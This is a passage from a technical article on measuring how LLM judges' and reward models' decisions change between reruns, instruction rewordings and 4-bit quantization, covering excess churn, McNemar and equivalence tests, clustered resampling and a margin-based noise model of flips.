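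Most of the verdicts that changed in the label-only version became ties. The verdict changed from a winner to a tie on 31.4% of prompts, from a tie to a winner on 6.2%, and from one winner to the other on 4.0%. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The missing reasoning may not fully explain this, because the label-only version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors.

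Reversals, in which two runs name opposite winners, are rarer than the churn figures suggest, which matters to a developer who wants preference labels. Two default runs reversed on only 2.0% of prompts. The accuracy-first criteria reversed the winner on 5.1% of prompts, 3.3 points more than the average for reruns. The label-only version exceeded that average by between 2 and 3 points, so the accuracy-first criteria had a larger effect by this measure.

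Yorke had no answer key and so couldn't say which version was more accurate, but a computer could check the answers to a few prompts. For one programming problem, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three worked examples in the prompt and o3-mini's passed them all. The default judge called the failing program the clear winner in May, but reversed its verdict when Yorke repeated the run in August.

Yorke's rerun disagreement of 21.2% is more than twice the highest rate that Ayyagari found in pairwise comparisons. Yorke chose two models with nearly equal overall scores, so many prompts produced near-ties, which are the outcomes that change most. Each outcome also combines two verdicts, one for each order of the answers, and a change in either verdict can change the outcome. If the judge calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers an answer in the other, Yorke's rule records a win, but counting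 these cases as ties lowers the figure only to 19.3%. The required output may matter more. Versions that asked for reasoning had rerun disagreement of 18% to 21%, compared with 2% to 7% for versions that asked only for a label.

A model's rank can be uncertain even when its score is stable. Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models using Arena-Hard's own scoring, and it came 11th, 7th and 11th in the three default runs.

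### What excess churn measures

Suppose a judge chooses between answers A and B. On one item, the old version picks A with probability p and the new version picks A with probability q. Two independent runs of the old version disagree if the first picks A and the second picks B, or the other way round:

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

In the same way, two runs of the new version disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each version disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two rerun disagreements gives

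$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big] = p^2-2pq+q^2 = (p-q)^2$$

Excess churn is therefore the squared change in the judge's probability, averaged over items. If ties are possible, it is half the sum of the squared changes in the three probabilities, which follows from a formula in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026).

| Probability of A, old → new | Rerun disagreement, old | Rerun disagreement, new | Churn | Excess churn |
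| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 → 0.7 | 50% | 42% | 50% | 4% |
| 0.3 → 0.7 | 42% | 42% | 58% | 16% |
| 0.7 → 1.0 | 42% | 0% | 30% | 9% |
| 0.5 → 1.0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.0 → 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Squaring makes modest shifts look tiny. A move from 0.5 to 0.7 takes the judge from undecided to favouring A by more than two to one, but it adds only 4 points of excess. If half the prompts moved from 0.5 to 0.7 and the other half from 0.5 to 0.3, every prompt would have shifted by 20 points, but the overall score would stay the same and the excess would be only 4 points.

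The same excess can also come from very different changes. If Yorke's accuracy-first criteria moved probability between only two of the three outcomes, an excess of 6.7% could mean that 6.7% of prompts changed completely, or that the probabilities for every prompt shifted by about 26 percentage points. Excess churn describes the whole set and doesn't identify which prompts changed. Psychologists have the Reliable Change Index for assessing changes in one person's score.

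An excess can appear even when the judge's usual choice stays the same. In the third row of the table, both versions usually pick A, but the excess is 9% because the new version is more consistent. Yorke counts this kind of excess as part of the effect of the instructions. Greater consistency probably contributed to the large label-only figures, since those versions varied much less between runs, but it is unlikely to explain them fully because the share of ties more than doubled.

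It's important to run both versions twice. If a developer reruns only the old version and subtracts its rerun disagreement from the churn, the third row gives 30% − 42% = −12%, and the fourth row gives zero even though an undecided judge has become certain. Yorke's label-only excess is 20.5 points if we subtract only the default's rerun disagreement, and 36.0 points if we subtract only the label-only version's.

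The derivation also requires runs to be independent. If a provider reuses stored replies, two runs of the same version will agree too often, and the effect of new instructions will appear larger than it is.

### Rewording the instructions

Yorke's versions differed in meaning, so some changes were reasonable. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested instructions that were supposed to mean the same thing. For example, judges answered yes or no to whether a statement was "factually correct" in one version and "accurate" in the other. Twenty-five judges assessed 880 items, reading each item twice with one wording and twice with another.

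In all four tasks, rewording changed more verdicts than rerunning did. The average difference was 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for checking facts, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider a difference of less than 2 points too small to matter in practice. When they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the differences for rating coherence and checking facts were clearly above 2 points.

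Coherence has the largest excess partly because its five-point scale has more boundaries to cross. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low, the excess fell to 7.4 points.

Noise in a judge's verdicts can hide the effect of wording. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B always agreed with itself when the wording stayed the same but agreed on only 66.8% of items when it changed, an excess of 33.2 points. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on 63.0% of items with the same wording and 62.8% across wordings. It changed more verdicts than Llama did when the wording changed, so its excess of only 0.2 points doesn't mean it is more stable. Under the formula, a reversal that moves a consistent judge's probability of a given verdict from 0 to 1 gives an excess of 100%, but the same reversal gives only 16% if noise keeps the probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7.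 For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues leave out results where a judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of items.

The way a developer runs the judge can have the same effect. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured excess fell from 20.6 points to 12.4.

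All this depends on the two wordings having the same meaning. In an earlier version of the benchmark, one wording sometimes asked whether a text contained errors, so the correct answer for an accurate text was "no" under that wording and "yes" under the other. A judge that answered both correctly therefore looked inconsistent. The current version avoids such reversals, but nobody has independently checked that the wordings in each pair are equivalent.

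Yagubyan instead compared majority verdicts. Two judges each assessed ten questions 20 times with each of two wordings, and the majority verdict differed between wordings for 5 of the 20 pairs of judge and question. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because two sets of 20 runs with the same wording can also have different majorities on a close question.

### How many votes make a verdict stable

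Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces rerun disagreement, but the benefit depends on how close the item is. If runs are independent and there are two possible verdicts, we can calculate the chance that a majority vote returns the judge's more frequent verdict:

| Share of runs with the more frequent verdict | 1 run | 3 runs | 11 runs | 51 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
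| 90% | 90% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 63% | 76% |

Yagubyan found the same pattern when each judge compared every pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1. A single run matched the majority of the 50 in 86.6% of cases. It took about 3 runs to reach 90% agreement and 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 questions with the most variation, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough to reach 95%. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers in each run, so some of the variation may reflect their position in the prompt. Yagubyan also chose answers of similar quality, so easier comparisons should need fewer runs, as should a temperature of 0.

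Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the share of runs that go against the majority, and it averaged 13.6%. Two runs disagree with each other more often than that. If 14% of runs on a question go against the majority and there are only two possible verdicts, two runs disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time. So Yagubyan's estimate that one verdict in seven would change on a rerun is too low.

Voting can improve accuracy as well as consistency. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight judges check summaries for factual errors, with random sampling switched on. They compared the verdicts with human labels, using an accuracy measure that weights correct and incorrect summaries equally.

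| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling makes judges consistent but less accurate. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is weak, since the losses are no larger than the usual variation between runs. The gains from voting are larger. Switching off sampling also doesn't make a close decision any less close, but only makes the judge give the same answer each time.

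Averaging grades is the equivalent of voting. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small check in which a judge graded 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's five grades rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between the average grades and the intended ranking stayed at about 0.88. The ranking was easy to preserve because the responses came from three widely separated levels.

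Voting also makes it easier to detect an intervention's effect. The item that moved from 0.5 to 0.7 had an excess of 4%. If the developer compares majorities of 11 runs, the old version still picks A half the time, but the new version picks it 92% of the time, and the excess rises to about 18%. Running every item 11 times is expensive, so Yagubyan suggests running each item 5 to 10 times to find the close calls, then running only the close calls 20 to 50 times each.

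## Statistical tests for changed decisions

After running an old and a new evaluator on the same items, a developer needs separate tests to determine whether accuracy changed, whether more decisions changed than in a rerun, and which items' decisions changed.

### Whether accuracy changed

Quinn McNemar published the standard test in 1947. It uses only the flips, because items that both versions got right or both got wrong don't make either version more accurate than the other. If the versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be positive as negative, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the flips did. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

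The retrained evaluator in the earlier 1,000-pair example had 60 negative flips and 70 positive ones. If you tossed a fair coin 130 times, heads and tails would split at least that unevenly 43% of the time, so the one-point gain could easily be due to chance. An update with no negative flips and 10 positive ones would also gain one point, but ten fair tosses all land the same way only 2 times in 1,024.

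| | High-churn update | Low-churn update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative flips | 60 | 0 |
| Positive flips | 70 | 10 |
| Churn | 13% | 1% |
| Change in accuracy | +1 point | +1 point |
| p-value | 0.43 | 0.002 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the change | −1.2 to +3.2 | +0.4 to +1.6 |

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) point out in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that this exact form of the test is too conservative when there are few flips. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. With 1 negative and 7 positive flips, the exact p-value is 0.07 and the mid-p value is 0.04. The developer should choose which version to use before seeing the result.

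A developer who just wants to know whether compression made a model worse can use a one-sided test, which checks only for a drop in accuracy. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used one in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, with about 25,000 benchmark questions. Two ways of compressing Llama 3.1 8B flipped similar shares of its scores, 8.7% and 9.0%, so a limit on churn would have treated them alike. But one left accuracy almost unchanged, while the other lowered it by 0.8 points (p = 0.00002).

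Running many tests produces false alarms. Shewale and colleagues ran 66 McNemar tests on compressed evaluators, and 41 had p-values below 0.05. Of these, 33 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

McNemar's test measures whether the flips are balanced, not how many there are. The compressed reward model with 60 negative flips and 59 positive ones has a p-value of 1.00, although 119 decisions changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a more extreme case from public test records. When a compressed language model answered 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The p-value was again 1.00, although about a third of the scores changed. Of 1,707 such comparisons, 145 showed identical accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of those, answers had still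 flipped in both directions.

A non-significant result doesn't establish that accuracy stayed the same, because the test may have had too few items to detect a change. To show that accuracy is practically unchanged, the developer has to choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and run an equivalence test. The usual test passes if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin. For the high-churn update, this interval runs from −0.9 to +2.9 points, so the update is neither significantly better nor equivalent within 2 points. For the low-churn update, it runs from +0.5 to +1.5 points, so the gain is statistically significant but small enough for the update to count as equivalent within 2 points.

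About 70% of Singh's comparisons, like the high-churn update, had too little data to show either a difference or equivalence. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had a margin stated in advance.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which compared old and new versions of judges that grade essays, shows why it helps to report both kinds of test. None of the five updates passed the equivalence test, but for four of them the interval excluded zero, so agreement with human graders had demonstrably changed. For the fifth, the data showed neither equivalence nor a change.

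The number of items an equivalence test needs is proportional to churn. At 13% churn and a 2-point margin, Singh's formula gives 2,010 items. This gives about a 60% chance of passing if the true difference is zero, not the 80% Singh states, because the test fails if the estimate is too far from zero in either direction. An 80% chance requires about 2,800 items.

### Why churn makes improvements costly to detect

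Churn has the same effect on tests for an improvement. If d is the true change in accuracy, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is approximately

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{\text{churn}-d^2}{d^2}$$

Under a formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), detecting a one-point gain requires about 10,200 items at 13% churn and 780 at 1% churn. The extra flips mostly cancel out, but they add noise to the difference.

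Cormier and colleagues used a one-sided test to calculate how many flips must be positive for a significant result when a developer labels only the flips.

| Flips labelled | Positive flips needed | True share of positive flips for a 95% chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 96% |
| 100 | 59 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 52% |

In their example, a classifier improves from 90% to 91% accuracy. If churn is 1%, every flip is positive and 10 labels are enough. If churn is 19%, only 10 flips in 19 are positive, and they estimate that almost 1,000 labels are needed. This estimate is optimistic, because 1,000 flips would contain about 526 positive ones on average and the update would pass only about half the time. A 95% chance of passing requires nearly 4,000 labels.

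Items that never flip make the evaluation longer without helping the test. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half the questions but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression later caused. The smaller set is useful for comparing versions of a model, but accuracy on it no longer measures accuracy on the original benchmark.

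### Items that share a prompt

McNemar's test assumes that flips are independent, which is false when several comparisons share a prompt. In RewardBench 2, for example, an update that lowers a correct answer's score may reverse its comparisons with all three wrong answers at once.

Suppose the low-churn update's ten positive flips came from just three prompts, and flips on the same prompt always go the same way. The ten flips then count as only three independent coin tosses, and the p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.25.

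A common remedy is the clustered bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. If a test has 500 prompts, the developer draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each time a prompt is drawn, the new set includes all its comparisons and both versions' decisions on them. The developer calculates the change in accuracy, or the churn, for this set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The range spanned by the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

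Shewale and colleagues used this method for four compressed reward models that had judged the same maths problems. Together, the models had 146 negative flips and 54 positive ones. McNemar's test gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, which overstated the evidence because all four models shared the problems. When the researchers resampled whole problems, they estimated that negative flips outnumbered positive ones by 63 to 122, so compression still clearly did harm.

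The effect of grouping depends on the number of items in each group and how similar they are. If a group contains m items with correlation ρ between them, the variance of the average grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to only 350 prompts. Although the correlation was only 0.17, there were about 25 responses per prompt, so the data held only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses.

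The effect of clustering on interval width can also be small. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a judge made 1,200 comparisons between research proposals, six for each of 200 sets of papers. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a 10% increase on one reading test and a threefold increase on another.

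When comparing two versions of an evaluator, only correlation between the changes in its scores matters. If both versions do equally well on every comparison from an easy prompt, this cancels out. Kotawala tested neighbouring models in an MMLU-Pro ranking and grouped the questions by subject. For seven of the nine pairs, the grouping didn't change whether the benchmark had enough questions to confirm the gap. But one gap was concentrated in a few subjects, and the number of questions needed to confirm it rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. An evaluator update that mainly affects coding prompts could cause the same problem even if no two comparisons share a prompt.

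Resampling can't make up for having very few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard formulas for grouped questions can also give misleading confidence intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. If a study has only 20 prompts, finding more prompts is therefore better than adding comparisons to the same ones.

### Whether more decisions changed than in a rerun

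Testing whether churn is above zero makes little sense, since harmless differences also cause flips. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B with the same settings, 1.3% of its scores flipped. Hardware or software changes that should have had no effect flipped 2.4% to 2.8%.

Excess churn is the churn between the two versions minus the average disagreement between reruns of the same version. To test it, the developer runs each version at least twice, then resamples the prompts to compute a confidence interval, keeping all the runs for a prompt together. If the whole interval is above zero, the intervention changed more decisions than rerunning alone would.

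Another option is a permutation test. If an intervention had no effect, it wouldn't matter which runs came from which version. With two runs of each version, the developer can randomly reassign the four verdicts on every item, two to "old" and two to "new", recalculate the excess, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of reassignments with an excess at least as large as the observed one. When items share a prompt, the same reassignment should apply to all of them.

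*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) illustrates why both versions need a rerun. It measured how much of a judge's top-rated 30% changed between versions and between reruns of the same version. For a Mistral judge, about 34% changed between versions, compared with 38% when the old version was rerun and 2.7% when the new version was rerun. The change between versions exceeded the average of the two rerun rates by 13.8 points. Rerunning only the old version would have suggested that the update had no effect.

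### Which items changed

A judge that is undecided on an item will often flip in a rerun, so one flip is weak evidence that the intervention changed its decision on that item. The developer needs to run the judge repeatedly and have a way to tell a change from noise. If a reward model gives identical scores every time, each flip is a real change.

Psychologists face the same problem when a patient's questionnaire score changes after therapy. In 1991, Jacobson and Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index, which divides the change in a person's score by the size of change that measurement error would typically produce. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted it to language models, with a benchmark question in place of the patient:

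1. Run each version ten times on every question and record p, the share of correct answers.
2. Estimate the reliability r, which is how closely a repeat of the experiment would reproduce these shares. Cacioli split the ten runs into two random sets of five, correlated their results across questions, and adjusted the correlation upwards because each set had only half the runs. The estimate is the median of 1,000 such splits.
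3. For each version, calculate the standard error of measurement, SEM = SD(p) × √(1 − r), where SD(p) is the standard deviation of the shares across questions.
4. Combine the two errors into the standard error of a difference:

$$S = \sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2+\text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}$$

5. Divide each question's change in p by S. A result above 1.96 is a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 is a reliable deterioration.

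Cacioli tested updates to two small open-weight models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions at a temperature of 0.7. For Llama, the two errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so S was 0.085 and a reliable change had to exceed 0.167. This means at least two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten.

| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
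| Reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Reliably changed, total | 21.3% | 28.0% |

Cacioli also compared the Llama results with the usual method, a single run of each version at temperature 0. That method missed 179 of 425 reliable changes, or 42%. It found 329 changes, of which 83, or 25%, were noise according to the index.

These figures depend on the index correctly identifying reliable changes, and it probably flags too many changes as reliable. It uses one margin of error for every question, although results vary most on questions that a model gets right about half the time. Even if the model's chance of answering such a question correctly hasn't changed, two sets of ten runs will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time. The average error looks small because, on most questions, the models were either always right or always wrong.

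Many of the changes are nevertheless too large to be noise. If a model's chance of answering a question correctly stayed the same, its score would shift by four or more correct answers out of ten at most 12% of the time. Of the questions Cacioli kept for detailed analysis, about 300 of 952 for Llama and 470 of 652 for Qwen shifted by that much.

This analysis left out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, which were 52% of the benchmark for Llama and 67% for Qwen. Of the remaining questions, 86% changed reliably for Qwen. The Llama figure is uncertain because Cacioli reports 591 reliable changes in the detailed analysis but only 426 in the whole benchmark.

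Among the questions that changed reliably, all those with low initial accuracy improved, and most of those with high initial accuracy got worse. Some of this is regression toward the mean. An extreme result is often partly luck, and a question with no correct answers in ten runs can only stay the same or improve. But regression doesn't explain why Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, while both improved in the other three subjects tested.

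Cacioli's permutation test shuffled the version labels 1,000 times. Qwen's 254 deteriorations fell short of the 299 needed to exceed 95% of the shuffles, while its improvements and both Llama counts exceeded their thresholds. The thresholds closely match those expected if each changed question were equally likely to improve or deteriorate, with 560 changed questions in Qwen and 426 in Llama. This suggests that the test, like McNemar's, only checked whether changes in one direction outnumbered those in the other. If 426 is the correct Llama total, its roughly 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations would both have fallen short of the threshold of 229 rather than exceeded it.

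The experiment tested models answering questions, not judging answers. To apply the method to a judge, a developer could replace the share of correct answers with the share of runs that prefer answer A, which needs no labels. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would be a safer way to compare the two shares for each item. With ten runs per version, a change from 3 votes for A to 7 isn't significant (p = 0.18), but a change from 2 to 8 is (p = 0.02). A developer who tests 1,000 items this way also has to correct for the number of tests, so finding individual changes usually takes many more than ten runs per version.

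## Which decisions change when an evaluator is compressed

Compressed reward models are easier to study than judges whose verdicts vary between runs, because a reward model calculates its score without sampling words, and the compressed version has the same training as the original.

The usual way to compress an evaluator is 4-bit quantization. It replaces each of the model's weights, normally stored as a 16-bit number, with one of 16 values, which cuts the memory for the weights to roughly a quarter. Each group of weights shares a scale factor that stretches the 16 values to cover the group's range. Rounding leaves a small error in almost every weight, and together these errors shift the evaluator's scores.

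The number of decisions that 4-bit quantization changes depends heavily on how many weights share a scale factor. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, quantized a typed decision model, which reads a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Quantization changed 5.5% of the model's decisions when each group of 32 weights had its own scale factor, and 76% when each weight matrix had only one.

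Even here, a few flips can come from rerunning the model. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) covers two other typed decision models. In one, 4-bit compression changed 136 decisions, and restarting the compressed version changed up to 22. The second and third runs differed from each other on 4 decisions, but each differed from the first on 22, so comparing just two runs could have understated the variation. Khan and Tiwari, who ran everything on one machine, reran the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and saw no changes in 2,294 decisions.

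### Flips at equal accuracy

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues compressed chat models with six quantization methods and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

It's surprising that changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel out. On a question with four options, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, but changing a wrong answer has only about a one-in-three chance of making it right. The models also start with more right answers than wrong ones on most benchmarks.

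Dutta and colleagues explain the balance using the margin, which they define as the gap in probability between a model's two most likely options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compressing the model with one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Suppose a model with these rates starts with 650 right answers out of 1,000. It would have about 33 negative flips and 46 changed wrong answers. If half of those 46 became right, there would be 23 positive flips, so 56 scores would change while accuracy fell by 1 point. Dutta and colleagues report only that the share of changed wrong answers that become right is typically above a third. With just two options, all 46 would become right and accuracy would rise. Positive flips can therefore offset negative flips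 more easily when an evaluator chooses between two answers.

Harder tasks had more flips. One 4-bit method flipped 3 to 6% of scores on PIQA, an easy test of physical common sense, and 8 to 16% on MMLU, which is harder. Larger models usually had fewer flips than smaller ones.

### Churn in reward models and judges

Shewale and colleagues ran the same kind of test on evaluators, using RewardBench. They compressed eight reward models, six from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and two from a family called GRM, with up to four 4-bit methods:

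- INT4 rounding uses evenly spaced values.
- NF4 puts more of its values near zero, where most weights lie.
- FP4 uses a very small floating-point format.
- GPTQ uses sample text to choose the rounding, so that each layer's output changes as little as possible.

The table shows churn for the Skywork models, whose names give their size in billions of weights.

| Reward model | Accuracy before | NF4 | FP4 | INT4 rounding | GPTQ |
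| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 87.5% | 6.8% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.4% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 92.1% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 94.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Churn in the GRM models was between 2.7% and 5.0%. In Shewale and colleagues' figures, churn varied more with the choice of model than with the choice of compression method. The smallest model flipped six to nine times as many decisions as the largest, while INT4 rounding flipped at most 1.8 times as many as NF4 on the same Skywork model. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the compression method matters more.

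The compression method still affects how many decisions flip. FP4 is the default 4-bit setting in bitsandbytes, a widely used compression library, and it flipped more decisions than NF4 in all eight reward models. A developer can therefore reduce churn by changing that setting from FP4 to NF4. GPTQ was less predictable. On the Llama 1B model, it flipped more decisions than simple rounding, although its error in the layer outputs that Shewale and colleagues checked was only about a third as large.

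Decisions flipped most often on hard pairs. Churn reached 12 to 13% on pairs where the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction, compared with low single digits on easy chat pairs.

Shewale and colleagues also compressed three judges. They defined the margin as the difference between a judge's raw scores for the verdicts "A" and "B", just before conversion to probabilities, averaged over both orders of the answers. INT4 rounding of Qwen2.5 7B caused 94 negative and 96 positive flips, so 6.4% of verdicts changed while accuracy rose by 0.07 points. The weakest judge, Qwen2.5 3B, changed 37.6% of its verdicts under the same method. Choosing at random would have changed about 50%.

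### The case with 60 negative and 59 positive flips

The Llama 1B reward model's accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38% with NF4 quantization, and its churn was 4.0% (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 4.7%).

Compression flipped 2.3% of the evaluator's right decisions and 17.1% of its wrong ones. The evaluator had made 7.6 times as many right decisions as wrong ones, but the wrong ones were 7.5 times as likely to flip, so compression flipped almost the same number of each.

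The other methods didn't produce this balance on the same model.

| Method | Negative flips | Positive flips | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NF4 | 60 | 59 | −0.03 points |
| FP4 | 136 | 72 | −2.14 points |
| INT4 rounding | 128 | 82 | −1.54 points |
| GPTQ | 200 | 74 | −4.22 points |

The accuracy check would therefore have caught three of the four changes but missed the NF4 change, even though the NF4 version chose a different best answer out of 64 on about a third of maths problems.

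### A noise model of flips

Shewale and colleagues use a simple formula to estimate how likely each decision is to flip. It assumes that compression changes a decision's margin from m to m + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the value of m.

If m is positive, the decision flips when ε is below −m. The chance of this is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If m is negative, ε has to be above |m|, which is equally likely because the curve is symmetric. So in both cases

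$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

A developer can measure σ by scoring the same pairs with both versions and taking the standard deviation of the changes in margin. For the Llama 1B model with NF4, σ was 0.87 on half of RewardBench. The next table uses that value, and its third column shows each margin as a preference, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Margin | Score difference | Implied preference for the favoured answer | Chance of a flip |
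| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5σ | 0.44 | 61% | 31% |
| 1σ | 0.87 | 70% | 16% |
| 2σ | 1.74 | 85% | 2% |

At a margin of zero, the chance of a flip is 50%. Expected churn is the average of this chance over all decisions. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 decisions, with 100 at each margin in the table and 700 at margins above 4σ. It should flip about 31 + 16 + 2 = 49 of them, or 4.9%, and about 47 of those flips should come from the 200 closest decisions.

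The real flips also occurred mostly at small margins. In all 30 combinations of reward model and method, at least 89% of flips had a margin below 2σ, which Shewale and colleagues call the vulnerability window. For the Llama 1B model with NF4, 18% of decisions and 98% of flips fell within this window. These figures come from a larger set that adds comparisons between correct and misleading maths solutions.

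The margin is a good predictor of which decisions flip, even without the formula. If you pick one flipped and one unflipped RewardBench decision at random, the flipped one has the smaller margin about 93% of the time. Dividing every margin by the same σ doesn't change their order, so this result doesn't test the formula.

### Why small reward models flip more

A small reward model makes a larger share of its decisions at margins small enough for compression to reverse. This share depends on the noise from compression, σ, relative to the spread of the margins. In the Qwen3 reward models quantized to NF4, σ was 0.34 times the standard deviation of the margins at 0.6B and 0.10 times at 8B. The noise fell by only about a third, so most of the improvement came from wider margins.

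A simplified calculation shows how much this ratio matters. If the margins also followed a normal distribution around zero, with standard deviation s, the noise model would give

$$\text{churn} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma}{s}\right)$$

This is 10.4% for a ratio of 0.34 and 3.2% for 0.10. The actual figures were lower, at 6.8% and 1.2%. One reason is that an accurate reward model usually prefers the better answer, so its margins centre above zero and fewer are near-ties.

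The ratio also allows comparisons between model families. The Llama reward models score on a narrower scale than the Qwen3 ones, so a smaller σ doesn't necessarily mean their decisions are more stable. Across the models, the share of decisions inside the vulnerability window correlated with the damage from compression at 0.96, compared with 0.78 for σ alone.

### Where the noise model fails

The noise model predicts too many flips for reward models. Shewale and colleagues measured σ on half of RewardBench and used it to predict churn on the other half. The prediction was too high in all 30 combinations. For the Llama 1B model with NF4, predicted churn was 7.3% and actual churn was 3.8%. In the 16 combinations they tabulate, predicted churn was 1.3 to 2.5 times actual churn.

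They leave this gap unexplained. Perhaps a few pairs with very large shifts raise σ, while most near-ties shift much less. The shape of the curve may still be about right. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested it on the token choices of two compressed language models. Choices with a margin below 0.1 flipped 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. With σ fitted to the observed flips, the curve was off by an average of only 0.1 points in one model and 0.8 in the other.

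The noise model also doesn't explain why negative and positive flips cancelled in the Llama 1B model. Random shifts affect right and wrong decisions alike, and an accurate evaluator has more right decisions than wrong ones among its near-ties, so it should have more negative flips than positive ones. On half of the larger set of comparisons, the noise model predicted 86 negative and 42 positive flips, but the actual counts were 41 and 49. The right decisions were more stable than their margins suggested. The same was true in the other combinations, where the model overpredicted negative flips by a factor of 1.1 to 2.4 but was usually within 20% for positive ones.

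Compression can also shrink margins. INT4 rounding shrank the smallest reward model's margins by about 40%. Shrinkage alone doesn't reverse any decision, but it makes each one easier to reverse. When Shewale and colleagues accounted for shrinkage and a constant shift, predictions improved in only 17 of 30 combinations.

The formula can predict far too few flips for judges. For Qwen2.5 3B with INT4 rounding, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the actual rate was 37.6%. Judges sometimes flipped at margins of 3σ to 5σ, although the formula puts the chance of a flip at 3σ at only about 1 in 740.

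A developer can avoid the formula by measuring churn on a sample and assuming the same rate elsewhere. Shewale and colleagues compared this method with the noise model and with a logistic curve fitted to the margins and actual flips in the sample. The table shows the average error of each prediction in percentage points.

| Sample → new items | Noise model | Measured churn | Fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
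| 200 RewardBench pairs → other RewardBench pairs | 2.35 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
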